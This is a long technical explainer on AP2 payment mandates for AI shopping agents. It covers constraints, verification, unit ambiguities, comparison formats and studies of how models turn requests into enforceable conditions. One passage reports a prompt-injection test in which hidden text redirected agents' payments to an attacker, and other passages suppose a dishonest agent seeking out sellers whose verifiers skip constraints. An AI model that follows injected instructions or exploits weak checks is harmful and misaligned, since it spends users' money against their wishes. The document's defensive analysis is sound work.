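A shared hash ties the payment to the cart. In AP2's sneaker example, the agent buys a $199 pair under a $200 limit, and the closed checkout mandate and closed payment mandate contain the same hash of the merchant's signed cart.

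The hash also lets a bank refer to a cart without seeing what is in it. A hash of the cart alone would offer little privacy if the contents were easy to guess, because a bank could compute a hash for every pair of seats in the venue and see which one matched. To prevent this, AP2 calculates the hash from the cart and the merchant's signature together, and requires a type of signature that includes a random value. Two identical carts then have different hashes, and the bank can't reproduce them by guessing the seats.

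### What each party can see

A mandate can contain information that some verifiers don't need. If the user allowed three ticket sellers, the one that makes the sale doesn't need the names of the other two. AP2 and Verifiable Intent both use selective disclosure, a method of signing a whole document while revealing only parts of it.

The signed mandate lists the three approved sellers as hashes instead of names. Each hash comes from one seller's details plus a random value, which makes it impractical to guess the name from the hash. On Friday the agent gives the chosen seller its own entry and the matching random value. The seller computes the hash, finds it in the signed mandate and so knows that the user approved it as a seller. It can't read the other two entries. AP2 also lets the trusted surface add decoy hashes so that the seller can't tell how many alternatives there were.

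AP2 forbids any seller whose entry the agent has not revealed, so a dishonest agent can use this method to shorten the list of allowed sellers but not to add to it.

AP2's separation of checkout and payment mandates also helps keep the user's spending limit private. The $1,000 limit is in the open payment mandate, which the merchant doesn't need to see. A merchant that knew the limit could steer the agent towards seats that cost nearly $1,000. But a merchant that processes its own payments would also receive the payment mandate and presumably learn the limit from it.

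### Checking the record in a dispute

If the user disputes the charge, someone has to combine the parts of the record held by the merchant and the payment companies. Under AP2, the checkout mandate and its receipt can come from the merchant or the agent. The payment mandate and its receipt can come from the agent, the credential provider, the card network or the payment processor.

The investigator first repeats the merchant's checks on the checkout mandate, including the signatures and the user's conditions. Next, they recalculate the hash of the stored cart and use it to check that the payment mandate belongs to the same purchase. Finally, they compare each receipt with the hash of its closed mandate. If everything matches, the mandates can be used under AP2 as evidence of what the user and every other party saw.

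This works only if the parties have kept the mandates in their original encoded form, together with the revealed entries, as AP2 specifies. Saving the same information in a different layout would change the hashes. AP2 sets no rule for how long to keep these records and has no automatic way for a bank to fetch a checkout mandate from a merchant, though the specification suggests that a future version could use the shared hash to look it up. EMVCo's draft framework proposes a shared service from which authorized parties could retrieve a user's approved instructions after a transaction. Without such a service, if the merchant has lost its copy of the checkout mandate, the only other listed source is the agent whose purchase the user is disputing.

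There is also a small gap between what a user signed and what they saw. AP2's documentation includes a sample request asking a user's wallet to approve the purchase of a Holland Lop rabbit for $150. The request contains the mandates and, separately, the confirmation text for the screen. The signature is good evidence of what the user saw only if the trusted surface made sure the two matched.

### What the record leaves out

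Suppose the agent buys two seats in row 22 for $900, and the user complains that they are too far from the stage. The record can prove that the user, or the agent's provider on their behalf, approved floor seats for up to $1,000. It can also prove that the merchant offered this cart, that the agent's key was used to sign for it, and that the verifiers accepted it.

But the user may have typed "I'd hate to be further back than row 15" on Monday. If the agent left that preference out of the draft and the user didn't notice, nothing in the mandates shows that the user wrote it. The record also doesn't show whether the agent found seats in row 6 at the same price, or why it chose row 22. The user would need the agent's chat and search logs to establish any of this, and AP2 doesn't require anyone to sign or keep those logs.

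The record leaves out the user's conversations with the agent, and this is partly deliberate. AP2 lists those conversations as sensitive information to be protected, and a merchant has no obvious need to read them. But because the record starts with the agent's finished draft, it can't be used to check whether the agent translated the user's request correctly.

*SPICE-INTENT-CHAIN* (2026), a proposed internet standard, would record this earlier stage in a log of the steps by which software processes and changes an instruction. If a language model rewrites the instruction, the log must contain signed copies of the text before and after, because the model may not give the same output again. For a step that uses fixed rules, an investigator can run the rules again and compare the results. A single hash of the whole log goes into the agent's access token, so that later changes to the log would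 be detectable.

For the concert tickets, a log like this could show that the model received the remark about row 15 and output only "floor seats", but not why it dropped the remark. The log would also give whoever stores it a detailed record of the user's private requests, so anyone adopting it for a payment system would still have to decide who could read it and when.

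## Which conditions can a mandate express, and how are they tested?

A signature protects a mandate's conditions from tampering, but a verifier can test them only if its software has the code to do so. AP2 defines ten types of constraint, two for checkout mandates and eight for payment mandates, each with its own test.

| Constraint | Mandate | A purchase passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Checkout | The seller is among the approved sellers that the agent has revealed |
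| Line items | Checkout | The cart holds the required number of acceptable items and nothing else |
| Allowed payees | Payment | The party that receives the money is on the list |
| Allowed payment instruments | Payment | The card or account is on the list |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | Payment | The company that starts a bank transfer for the user is on the list |
| Amount range | Payment | The payment is in the stated currency and between the minimum, if any, and the maximum |
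| Budget | Payment | This payment plus all earlier ones comes to no more than the total |
| Agent recurrence | Payment | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the number of payments is within the limit |
| Execution date | Payment | The payment date falls inside the window |
| Reference | Payment | The order belongs to the open checkout mandate whose hash the payment mandate contains |

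The lists of merchants and payees will often be identical, but the merchant tests one and the credential provider tests the other. If a dishonest merchant skipped its own check, the credential provider, which is the user's wallet, could still reject the payment. The budget and recurrence constraints apply to mandates that an agent uses more than once, and they only work if someone keeps track of earlier payments.

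An open mandate can also fix a value. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires verifiers to check that any value in the open mandate, such as a named payee, is unchanged in the closed one.

A purchase has to pass every constraint in the mandate. The lists inside a constraint allow alternatives, such as any of three sellers, but one constraint can't depend on another. A user who would pay $1,000 for the first ten rows but only $600 for the next ten can't express both limits in one pair of open mandates. The agent could ask the user to sign two pairs, one for each price. However, AP2's protection against duplicate orders is aimed at several orders under the same open mandate, so an agent with two pairs might buy four tickets.

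### Shoes, socks and maximum flow

The line-item constraint has the most complicated test. In AP2's example, the user wants one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of socks. A program has to decide whether a given cart correctly fills that order.

AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, a standard problem in computer science. Given a network of pipes with limited capacities, the task is to find the largest amount of water that can run from one end to the other. For a cart, the program builds the network as follows:

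1. It draws a pipe from the source to each entry on the user's list, with a capacity equal to the quantity required. Here the shoe entry and the sock entry each get a capacity of 1.
2. It draws a pipe from each product in the cart to the drain, with a capacity equal to the number of that product in the cart.
3. It connects each entry to every product in the cart that the entry accepts, with unlimited capacity.
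4. It finds the maximum flow. The cart passes if this equals both the total quantity on the user's list and the total number of items in the cart.

For a cart with red shoes and socks, one unit of flow goes through the shoe entry to the red shoes, and another goes through the sock entry to the socks. The total flow is 2, which equals both the number of items required and the number in the cart.

A cart with red shoes and blue shoes also has two items, but both connect to the shoe entry, which lets through one unit. No item connects to the sock entry, so the maximum flow is 1 and the cart fails.

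| Cart | Items required | Items in cart | Maximum flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red shoes, socks | 2 | 2 | 2 | Pass |
| Red shoes, blue shoes | 2 | 2 | 1 | Fail |
| Red shoes | 2 | 1 | 1 | Fail |
| Red shoes, blue shoes, socks | 2 | 3 | 2 | Fail |

Ticking items off a list works for this example but can fail when entries overlap. Suppose a parent wants a red or blue pair of shoes for one child and a red pair for another, and the cart contains one red pair and one blue pair. A simple program might assign the red pair to the first child, leaving only the blue pair for the second, who needs red. A maximum-flow algorithm always finds a valid assignment if one exists, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the list.

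A cart fails the test if the ticket seller adds an extra item, such as insurance. It would also fail if the seller listed its $35 fee as a separate item instead of including it in the total. AP2 leaves the cart's layout to the commerce protocol. The test also doesn't support splitting one open checkout mandate across several orders, so the agent couldn't buy one ticket from each of two sellers.

### Why an unknown constraint must fail

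Anyone can define a new type of constraint for AP2, so verifiers will sometimes receive a type they don't recognize. For example, if a mandate uses a new constraint to rule out standing tickets and the seller's software is too old to understand it, AP2 requires the software to refuse the order rather than ignore that constraint and test only the others.

A constraint can only reduce the set of purchases a mandate permits. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the sets of purchases that pass three constraints, the mandate permits only the purchases in all three sets. Leaving out A₃ can make the permitted set larger but never smaller. A verifier that ignored constraints it didn't understand could therefore err only by permitting too much, and a hostile agent could seek out sellers whose old software doesn't recognize newer constraints.

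*Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), a proposal to extend Mastercard's format of the same name, argues that a constraint nobody can evaluate leaves the agent's authority "unbounded". The paper reports that Mastercard's format also rejects unknown constraints in open mandates, however strict the verifier's settings are. "Unbounded" is too strong for the standing tickets, since the $1,000 limit would still apply, but it would be accurate if the unknown constraint were the only limit on spending.

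In AP2, if a cart breaks a constraint that the verifier understands, the verifier returns an error that ends the attempt. If the verifier can't evaluate a constraint, it returns an "unresolved constraint" error instead, and the user can then come back and approve the exact cart.

A verifier can also recognize a constraint without enforcing it. According to FARIGATE's documentation, its payment check records budget and recurrence constraints but doesn't yet enforce them, because that requires keeping track of earlier payments. The product's evidence record lists the constraints it enforced, but the check would still protect a user who relied on a budget no better than if it had ignored the budget as an unknown constraint.

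### The concert request as a mandate

Using only AP2's ten types, the concert request might look like this:

| Part of the request | Constraint | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "Two tickets" | Line items | Quantity 2 |
| "This concert" | Line items | Identifiers of tickets for the Saturday show |
| "No more than $1,000" | Amount range | Maximum 100000 cents, US dollars |
| "As soon as they go on sale" | Execution date | Friday, 10:00 to midnight |
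| "Near the main stage" | None | – |
| Not stated: who may sell the tickets | Allowed merchants, allowed payees | Three ticket sellers |
| Not stated: how to pay | Allowed payment instruments | The user's card |
| Not stated: seats together | None | – |

The price limit fits AP2's amount range well. The user didn't say whether the limit included fees, but the range applies to the whole payment, so the $35 fees count towards the $1,000. AP2 has no constraint on the price of an individual ticket. The currency also has to match, so the credential provider would refuse a charge in pounds even if it were worth only $500.

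The quantity fits too, although AP2's specification is slightly inconsistent about it. Under the maximum-flow test, one entry with a quantity of two accepts two different seats from its list. But the specification's description of that list requires "one and only one" of the acceptable items to be present, which would rule out two different seats. The test is presumably the intended rule, because it is much more detailed.

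A mandate can express only part of the timing. The execution date can stop the agent from paying before Friday, but no constraint can make it act quickly. Constraints only permit or forbid purchases, so an agent that did nothing all day would not violate any of them.

A mandate can't express "near the main stage" because the line-item test compares only identifiers. It has no field for a section, a row or a distance from the stage, and it ignores the title next to each identifier. On Monday, the sellers may not have published any seat identifiers. If each seller has one identifier for all its floor tickets and publishes it before the sale, the agent can draft the "floor tickets" mandate used in earlier examples, but that mandate still can't distinguish row 6 from row 22.

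Even a complete list of seats wouldn't let the user require two seats together. Suppose row 6 has seats 14 to 17 left, and the user would accept any two neighbours. One entry with a quantity of two would allow every pair, including 14 and 17. Two entries with a quantity of one each would also allow seats that aren't neighbours. To allow 14 and 15, one entry must accept 14 and the other 15. To allow 16 and 17, one entry must accept 16 and the other 17. The entry that accepts 15 must therefore also accept 16 or 17, and the test would allow that seat with 14, which is not next to it. The agent can still choose neighbouring seats, but the mandate can't require this unless the seller offers each pair as a single product.

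AP2's documentation uses the concert as an example of a purchase for an absent user, but its fully worked mandates are for one model of sneaker in one size, which has a known identifier. It also gives a request that "is not for a specific SKU" (product code) as a reason for a merchant to call the user back, which may well happen with the concert request.

### Adding the missing condition

One solution is to wait until the seats have identifiers. If a seller publishes its seat map on Thursday, the agent could draft a mandate that lists every acceptable seat, which for 15 rows of 40 seats would mean 600 identifiers per seller. Selective disclosure would hide all but the chosen seats from the seller. Nobody could sensibly review 600 codes, so the trusted surface would need to show the seats on a map. But if the identifiers only appear when the sale opens on Friday, the user must be present to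 sign and might as well approve the exact cart.

AP2 also allows new constraint types. Whoever defines one has to give it a unique name, specify its fields (including which ones an agent may hide), and provide an algorithm for testing it. AP2 recommends basing the name on an internet domain they control, so that two companies don't use the same name for different tests. A constraint called "com.example.seat_location", for instance, could list acceptable sections, set a highest row number, and require adjacent seats. The cart would also have to give the section and row in machine-readable form.

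This would express the condition far better than a list of identifiers, but few sellers would accept mandates that use it at first, because sellers have to refuse any constraint they don't support. An agent could leave the constraint out to get the tickets, but the user would then lose the protection. A large ticket company could define and support its own type, which would work for that company's customers but not for a mandate that covers three sellers.

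A third option is to include the wish as a description that nobody enforces. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) treats product descriptions this way, and "near the main stage" could presumably go in one. The signed text would be useful evidence if the user later complained about row 22, but it wouldn't prevent the purchase. A user who saw the phrase on the approval screen could also easily assume that someone would check it.

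The most practical approach for this concert is probably to list the sections, if the seller has published them, and include the user's own words as a description. A new constraint type would be better once enough sellers support it.

### Exact tests need exact units

Two verifiers will reach the same result only if they interpret the numbers the same way. AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the part of the specification that defines the amount range, requires the maximum to be a whole number of cents, so the concert-goer's limit of $1,000 is written as 100000. But the example below that definition has a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00, which appear to be in dollars. AP2's full documentation repeats the example.

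A strict program would reject 100.50 because it is not a whole number. A round number is more dangerous because it looks valid in either unit. If the agent's software and the verifier disagree about the unit, the limit is wrong by a factor of 100:

| Number in the mandate | What the agent's software means | What the verifier reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | $1,000 | 1,000 cents, or $10 | The verifier refuses the $940 tickets |
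| 100000 | 100,000 cents, or $1,000 | $100,000 | The verifier accepts any order up to $100,000 |

The user would notice the $10 limit as soon as the agent tried to buy anything, but could miss the $100,000 limit for months because every ordinary purchase would pass.

AP2's longer examples correctly give amounts in cents, such as 20000 for the $200 limit on the sneakers. But the budget constraint's definition doesn't state a unit, and its example, 1000.00, could mean $1,000 or $10. In the sneaker example, the readable copy of the merchant's cart gives the price as 199.0, while the payment mandate for the same cart gives 19900. FARIGATE warns that the specification's encoded examples contain copying errors and advises developers to test their software against AP2's reference code instead.

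The right factor also depends on the currency. In July, the e-commerce software company Replo (2026) changed its order data from decimal amounts such as "19.99" to whole numbers in the currency's smallest unit, so 1999 can mean $19.99, ¥1,999 or 1.999 Kuwaiti dinars. A program that always divided by 100 would get the dollar amount right, but its yen amount would be 100 times too small and its dinar amount ten times too large. Customers who haven't switched still receive decimals, so one company can use both conventions at once.

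The size of the smallest unit varies much more among cryptocurrencies. Coinbase's developer documentation page *Amount* defines a spending cap as a whole number of the asset's smallest unit, and recommends but doesn't require naming the asset. A cap of 1,000,000 is one dollar in USDC, a dollar-based digital currency with six decimal places, but a trillionth of a dollar in DAI, another dollar-based currency, which has 18 decimal places.

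Dates and counts can cause similar disagreements. AP2's recurrence test passes if the maximum number of payments is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences". If "current occurrences" means payments already made, a limit of 12 allows a thirteenth payment, because the test still passes after 12 payments. If it also includes the payment being tested, the limit allows only 12, as most people would expect. AP2 also requires payments to be far enough apart to count as "monthly", but doesn't specify whether 31 January and 28 February qualify.

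AP2 lets a payment mandate omit the execution date, in which case the payment is immediate. A verifier could then either compare the current date with the permitted window or skip the test. FARIGATE uses the current date and describes this as stricter than AP2's reference software, which implies that the reference software skips the test. If so, an agent could pay outside the user's Friday window by leaving out the date.

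### A proposal for conditions outside the purchase

All ten of AP2's constraints concern the purchase itself. Borthwick and Msebenzi propose a group of constraints on the circumstances in which the agent acts, such as whether a stock exchange is open or whether a digital wallet still contains enough money. For example, an agent with a valid mandate to buy shares could try to use it while trading in them is suspended.

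Neither the agent nor the merchant can be trusted to report such facts, so an outside party would observe them and sign a statement. In the Borthwick and Msebenzi version of May 2026, the verifier must fetch a new statement and check its signature and age, rather than accept the agent's claim that the condition holds. The verifier does this before checking price and items, and any failure stops the purchase.

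The concert's promoter could sign a statement that the general sale has opened. A constraint requiring this statement would stop the agent from buying from a reseller on Wednesday, including one advertising tickets it didn't yet have. Unlike a fixed date, the constraint would still work if the promoter moved the sale to another day.

The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a type of paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and the IETF has not endorsed it. The August version expires on 28 February 2027 unless renewed. It sets rules for the whole group of constraints but leaves the individual constraints to other documents, and so far it refers to only two, for markets and wallets. Borthwick has disclosed a patent relating to the wallet check.

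The August version would work with any mandate format that meets four requirements. The signature must cover the full list of constraints, the mandate must be tied to the agent's key, verifiers must reject unknown constraints, and the constraints must be tested before the action becomes irreversible. AP2 appears to meet all four.

### What other formats can express

Several older and competing formats also limit what software may do for a user. They differ mainly in how much they can express about the goods.

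OAuth is the standard behind buttons that let one app use an account at another company. Basic OAuth permissions are short labels such as "payments", which can't include an amount. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests, published as RFC 9396 in 2023, replaces the label with a structured description. Its payment example includes a creditor, an account and a sum of 123.50 euros. Each service defines its own types of request, so a ticket seller could define one with a section and a maximum row. As in AP2, the server has to refuse unsupported types. However, the user's approval normally produces an access token issued by that server, rather than a record signed by the user that an unrelated bank could check.

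Policy languages can express more. Cedar, which Amazon released as open-source software in 2023, lets a developer write conditions on any information that the application supplies. The rule with two prices, which doesn't fit in one pair of AP2 mandates, is easy to write:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"buyTickets", resource)
when {
  (context.row <= 10 && context.totalCents <= 100000) ||
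  (context.row <= 20 && context.totalCents <= 60000)
};
```

Cedar could also require adjacent seats by comparing their numbers. It refuses anything that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. Unlike AP2, Cedar skips any policy that can't run, perhaps because the cart has no row number. If it skips the policy above, the agent can't buy, but a skipped prohibition on standing tickets would no longer apply, so developers need to check their policies against the expected data in advance. Cedar also keeps no record of earlier payments and doesn't prove that the user agreed to the policy.

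OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol takes a narrower approach. In the version released in September 2025, the agent's payment credential comes with a single-use allowance that specifies a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, an expiry time and a checkout session identifier. According to Adyen's guide to the protocol, the session contains the items, the shopper and the delivery details. Because the allowance refers to a particular cart, it works more like a closed mandate than an open one, and the concert-goer would have no session to refer to on Monday.

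The *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a banking standards association, describes goods by category. Its example permits a purchasing agent to buy office supplies up to 2000, with human approval above 500. The currency is British pounds, but the example doesn't state whether 2000 means pounds or pence. A category is much easier to write than a list of products, but someone has to decide whether a coffee machine is an office supply. The approval threshold is useful because it lets the user specify in advance when the agent should ask, whereas an AP2 amount range only accepts or refuses.

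Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, can enforce a spending limit without relying on a merchant or bank to check it. Under ERC-20, the most common standard for tokens on the Ethereum blockchain, a user can let another account spend up to a fixed number of tokens. The contract subtracts each payment from this allowance and rejects any payment that exceeds what is left. It can check accounts and amounts, but it can't check a condition about concert seats unless someone supplies that information.

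| Format | Limits on money | Limits on goods | Who applies the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 version 0.2 | Amount per payment, total and frequency | Listed identifiers | Merchant and payment companies |
| Verifiable Intent | Similar to AP2 | Listed items, with descriptions for information only | Merchant and card network |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Whatever the service defines | Whatever the service defines | The service that receives the token |
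| Cedar | Any comparison with supplied data | Any comparison with supplied data | The application that runs Cedar |
| OpenAI and Stripe's allowance | One maximum | One checkout session | Payment provider |
| ERC-20 allowance | Remaining total in one token | None | The contract itself |

Among these formats, Cedar could express "row 15 or closer", as could OAuth with a purpose-built request type or AP2 with a new constraint. All three would need the seller to supply row numbers in a standard form, and someone would still have to decide that "near" means row 15.

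## How is a plain-language request turned into conditions?

A phrase like "near the main stage" has to be turned into a specific condition, such as floor tickets or rows 1 to 15, before it can go into a mandate. AP2 requires the agent to do this and to repeat the result back to the user, but leaves the method to the agent's developer.

Most of the evidence on how well language models turn plain-language requests into conditions comes from access control, where the task is to turn a sentence like "the technician needs the deployment server" into a rule about who may use which computer. Drafting a mandate is similar, since both tasks turn loose wording into conditions that software will enforce exactly. Some of the studies below involve payments, but none measured how often a model drafts the right AP2 mandate.

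### Filling in a form

In the simplest method, the model fills in a form with fixed fields, such as event, quantity and maximum price, and ordinary code rejects the form if any values are missing or malformed. *MACS* (2026), a design for a shopping assistant, extracts the customer's budget, excluded brands and required specifications in this way, and a separate program applies them to the product search.

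Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, tested 17 models on requests to a university's IT help desk. Network experts devised 50 scenarios, each worded nine ways, for a total of 450 requests. Each model had to work out who wanted access to what, from which device, and sometimes until when. An answer counted as correct only if the whole form matched the expected one.

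Accuracy ranged from 24.2% for the weakest model to 96.9% for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI. Extra pleasantries and irrelevant sentences made no significant difference, but vaguer wording did:

| Wording | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 (70B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every detail, including ID numbers | 100.0% | 98.7% | 72.7% |
| Needs context, such as "our gitlab server" | 96.0% | 78.7% | 27.3% |
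| Only implies the request, such as "gitlab is not working" | 94.7% | 72.7% | 9.3% |

"This concert" belongs in the second row because the agent needs a list of events to identify the concert the user means. The length of that list can also matter. When Wessner and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 the records of a much larger network, its accuracy fell below 20%, then recovered to more than 80% after a search step removed irrelevant records.

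The two best models also made different mistakes. In one scenario, a technician needed to log in to a deployment server, but only from his own PC. Each model translated two versions of the request 100 times. When the request named the technician and mentioned the PC directly, GPT-4.1 was right in 99% of runs, while Qwen3.5 chose the wrong server in 73%. When the request only implied that he would connect from his PC, GPT-4.1 left out the PC restriction in 60% of runs, while Qwen3.5 was right in 78%.

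NLAC separates translation from authorization. The model only fills in the form. A fixed algorithm then works out which rules would have to change, and the administrators of the affected departments approve or refuse the change. Similarly, an agent's draft mandate permits nothing until someone signs it. However, a concert-goer who signs a mandate may never have seen the venue, whereas a lab's administrator knows the lab's equipment. Wessner and colleagues leave open how well reviewers catch mistakes.

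### Choosing from approved templates

A company can narrow the model's job further by writing templates for common tasks. A ticket template might fix the action as "buy", restrict the seller to an approved list, and leave only the event, quantity and price for the model to fill in.

*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system like this for office work. An employee signs a sequence of templates before the work starts. Each template names a tool and fixes some of its inputs, and the model may fill only the slots that the template declares. Software compares every proposed action with the current template and blocks any that doesn't fit.

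One of their tests used 85 financial cases in which text hidden in the agent's reading material tried to change a payment, for example from $85 for a utility company to $500 for someone else. Without the system, GPT-4o-mini used the attacker's values in every case and DeepSeek-Chat used them in 51.8% of cases. GPT-5 used them in only 9.4%, mainly because it usually produced no usable payment. With the system, no altered payment went through.

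Those cases started from correct signed values, so they measured enforcement rather than translation. The restrictions also reduced the number of tasks the agent fully completed from five to four, out of 30 simulated office tasks without any attack. Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended tasks from their design because nobody can write templates for unforeseen steps.

The model can also pick the wrong template. *ceLLMate* (2025), a system that restricts what agents can do in a web browser, has the model select from ready-made policies and fill in values such as prices. Every model tested filled in the values correctly more than 80% of the time on shopping tasks. But when a user wanted to add a sofa under $300 to a wishlist, the model chose the policy for adding items to a shopping cart under a price limit, apparently because it matched the words about price and missed the difference between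 a wishlist and a cart.

### Writing rules and checking them with a solver

Forms and templates can't easily hold requests with exceptions, such as "up to $1,000 for the first ten rows but only $600 further back". For these, a model can write rules in a policy language such as Cedar, and a solver can check them. A solver is a program that determines whether any case satisfies a set of logical conditions. It therefore covers every purchase the policy's vocabulary can describe, not just the examples someone thought to test.

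The solver checks the policy against two bounds that a reviewer has approved. The upper bound U contains every purchase the policy may permit, and the lower bound L contains every purchase it must permit. If P is the set of purchases the policy does permit, the policy passes when L ⊆ P ⊆ U, meaning that P includes all of L and nothing outside U. For the concert, U might exclude every purchase over $1,000, while L might include two adjacent seats in row 6 for $940. If the policy fails, the solver can usually produce a counterexample, such as a $1,030 purchase that the policy would wrongly permit.

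Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, used checks of this kind to test leading models on 375 requirements. Under one requirement, finance managers can pay only approved invoices, and only in business hours. If the request comes from the company's own network, the invoice doesn't need approval, but the time limit still applies. If the network exception were written as a separate rule, as would be natural, managers on the company network could also pay at midnight, because that rule doesn't mention business hours.

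| Model | Wrote valid Cedar | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 30.7% |

These results may somewhat understate the models' ability. A model wrote the requirements, an automated system built the checks from them, and Zhou and colleagues reviewed only a sample, so some policies may have failed even though they followed a reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence. The models also had only one attempt and received no feedback. When a smaller model the researchers had trained was given its failed checks and the counterexamples, its success rate rose from 42.9% to 64.0%. Telling it only that it had failed added just two points.

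Training on one organization's vocabulary helped much more. The small model passed 7.8% of the tests for a simulated organization at first, and 94.9% after training on 1,024 examples with the same document types and actions but different combinations of rules. A large ticket company has a similarly fixed vocabulary of events, sections and prices, so it could probably translate requests for its own tickets far more reliably than a general agent.

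*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model express each sentence of the requirements as a separate condition, and a reviewer sees a plain-English version beside the original sentence. Software combines the approved conditions into upper and lower bounds, and the model then writes a policy and revises it until the solver finds no violation. On 200 cases with a known correct policy, this method produced an equivalent policy in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

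AutoCedar also prompts the reviewer to address gaps. If the requirements list some permitted cases, for instance, the reviewer has to say whether the list is complete. A user who mentions two ticket sellers might mean only those two or might be giving examples.

### Deriving a permission for each step

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system in which the user signs the request itself and each company works out what the request implies for it. A language model at the company translates the request into a short program. Fixed software then extracts the one action that concerns the company, along with the calculations and conditions that lead to it.

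For example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Chase's software derives a permission to pay Citi a quarter of the balance. If Citi provides a signed statement that the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300. If the agent asks for $301 or names a different recipient, Chase asks the user to approve the payment.

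Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, including 16 in banking and five in shopping, and on 634 actions that departed from those tasks. One shopping task was to buy the cheapest item under $80. The bank would release the money only if the item cost less than $80, the shop had added it to the cart, and the payment equalled the cart's total.

| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without further approval | Departures stopped |
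|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to include every detail | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

The other 29 original tasks left out a detail or referred to a file, and PAuth prompted the user about them. One request was to update next month's rent payment, but it didn't include the new amount. The researchers added 1,200 in their rewritten version. PAuth's perfect score therefore applies to requests that somebody has already made specific. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem. With the original concert request, a ticket seller using PAuth would have no value for "near the main stage" and would have to ask the user.

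They argue that translation errors would mostly cause unnecessary questions, because a wrong rule is very unlikely to match an attacker's account number by chance. That seems right for attacks, but it is less reassuring about honest misunderstandings, because the agent and the seller could misread the request in the same way. If both took "this concert" to mean Sunday, the seller would accept an order for Sunday tickets without asking anyone.

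PAuth also sends the full request to every company involved, so the ticket seller would learn the user's $1,000 limit. AP2 normally lets the agent withhold that limit from the merchant.

### Granting too much or too little

Accuracy figures usually count all wrong translations equally, but some permit purchases the user doesn't want and others block purchases the user does want.

| Mistake in translation | Effect | Concert example |
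|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a condition | Grants too much | No limit on the price |
| Uses a broader term | Grants too much | Any ticket at the venue, not just the floor |
| Loosens a number | Grants too much | A limit of $1,100 |
| Reads "less than" as "equal to" | Grants too little | Only orders of exactly $1,000 |
| Leaves out a permission | Grants too little | One of the three sellers is missing |
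| Chooses the wrong object | Both | Sunday's show instead of Saturday's |

All of these have parallels in the research. GPT-4.1's missing PC restriction is in the first row. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes models that turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. In its tests, a model that wrote policies directly left out the ownership condition in 60% of the cases that needed one, and 62.5% of its prohibition policies were wrong.

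*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) gives an example of the third kind, in which a model correctly records that a customer needs a car for six people but then searches for cars with at least five seats. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), a comparison of shopping agents, reports several cases of the fourth, in which agents treated "more than" or "less than" as an exact match. *ceLLMate*'s model erred in both directions when it chose the shopping cart instead of a wishlist, because this gave the agent a permission it didn't need and left it without one it did need.

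Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model sort software tools into categories such as "spend money" and "delete something", so users could ban a whole category. The model's labels failed to stop 14% of the tools that a ban should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When Yan sent the uncertain cases to the user, the share of missed tools fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. The model had mislabeled the remaining 11% with high confidence.

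### What each check can establish

A translation can pass several automatic checks and still be wrong, because each check compares it with something different.

| Check | What it can establish | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schema check | Every field is present and has the right type | A limit of $10,000 instead of $1,000 |
| Solver | The rules fit the approved requirements in every possible case | Approved requirements for the wrong night |
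| Second language model | Each rule probably matches the user's words | The bad knee that the user didn't mention |
| The user | These are the terms the user wants | A term the user didn't read or understand |

An example from Vatsa and colleagues shows why the solver isn't enough. A musician wants her band to be able to download her new album, and a model might translate this as permission for anyone whose role is "band member", which would let members of any band download it. Once a reviewer has approved that vocabulary, no later check can reveal the mistake, because the policy matches the approved conditions.

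A second model can sometimes catch such errors by comparing each rule with the sentence it came from. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this on access rules. The second model found 94.6% of 650 errors that the researchers had inserted, but real errors were harder to find. With the help of some fixed checks, the model flagged 75 of 714 sentences for human review, and these included 26 of the 31 real errors. Using two different models as judges reduced the number missed from five to four.

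For a mandate, this kind of check could catch a dropped price limit or the wrong number of tickets. It can't determine whether floor tickets are close enough, because the request doesn't contain the answer. Only the user can decide that, and only if the screen makes the choice clear.

### Where each value came from

Dakota, which makes software for digital-currency payments, offers an interface that drafts mandates from plain-language requests. In one example from its documentation, a customer asks to pay Beta Corp 1 USDC every week for three weeks. The agent drafts three scheduled payments and a mandate that permits at most 1 USDC per payment and one payment per week. The customer sees a readable summary, and the mandate has no effect until they sign it. If several wallets could fund a payment, the agent asks which one to use. The system rejects any draft that names an unknown recipient.

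Even this simple mandate contains a decision that the customer didn't make. Dakota's weeks begin on Monday at midnight UTC, so the mandate would permit one payment on Sunday and another on Monday. To review a draft properly, a user needs to know which values are their own. There are three possible origins:

- **Stated:** the value is in the user's own words, such as "two tickets".
- **Inferred:** the agent worked it out from the request or the circumstances.
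- **Defaulted:** the software filled a gap with a standard setting.

Inferred values can look like stated ones. In *MACS*, the software turns "for my son" into a preference for products suited to school, although the son might not be in school. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* lists it as a separate failure when a model presents its own assumption as something the user said.

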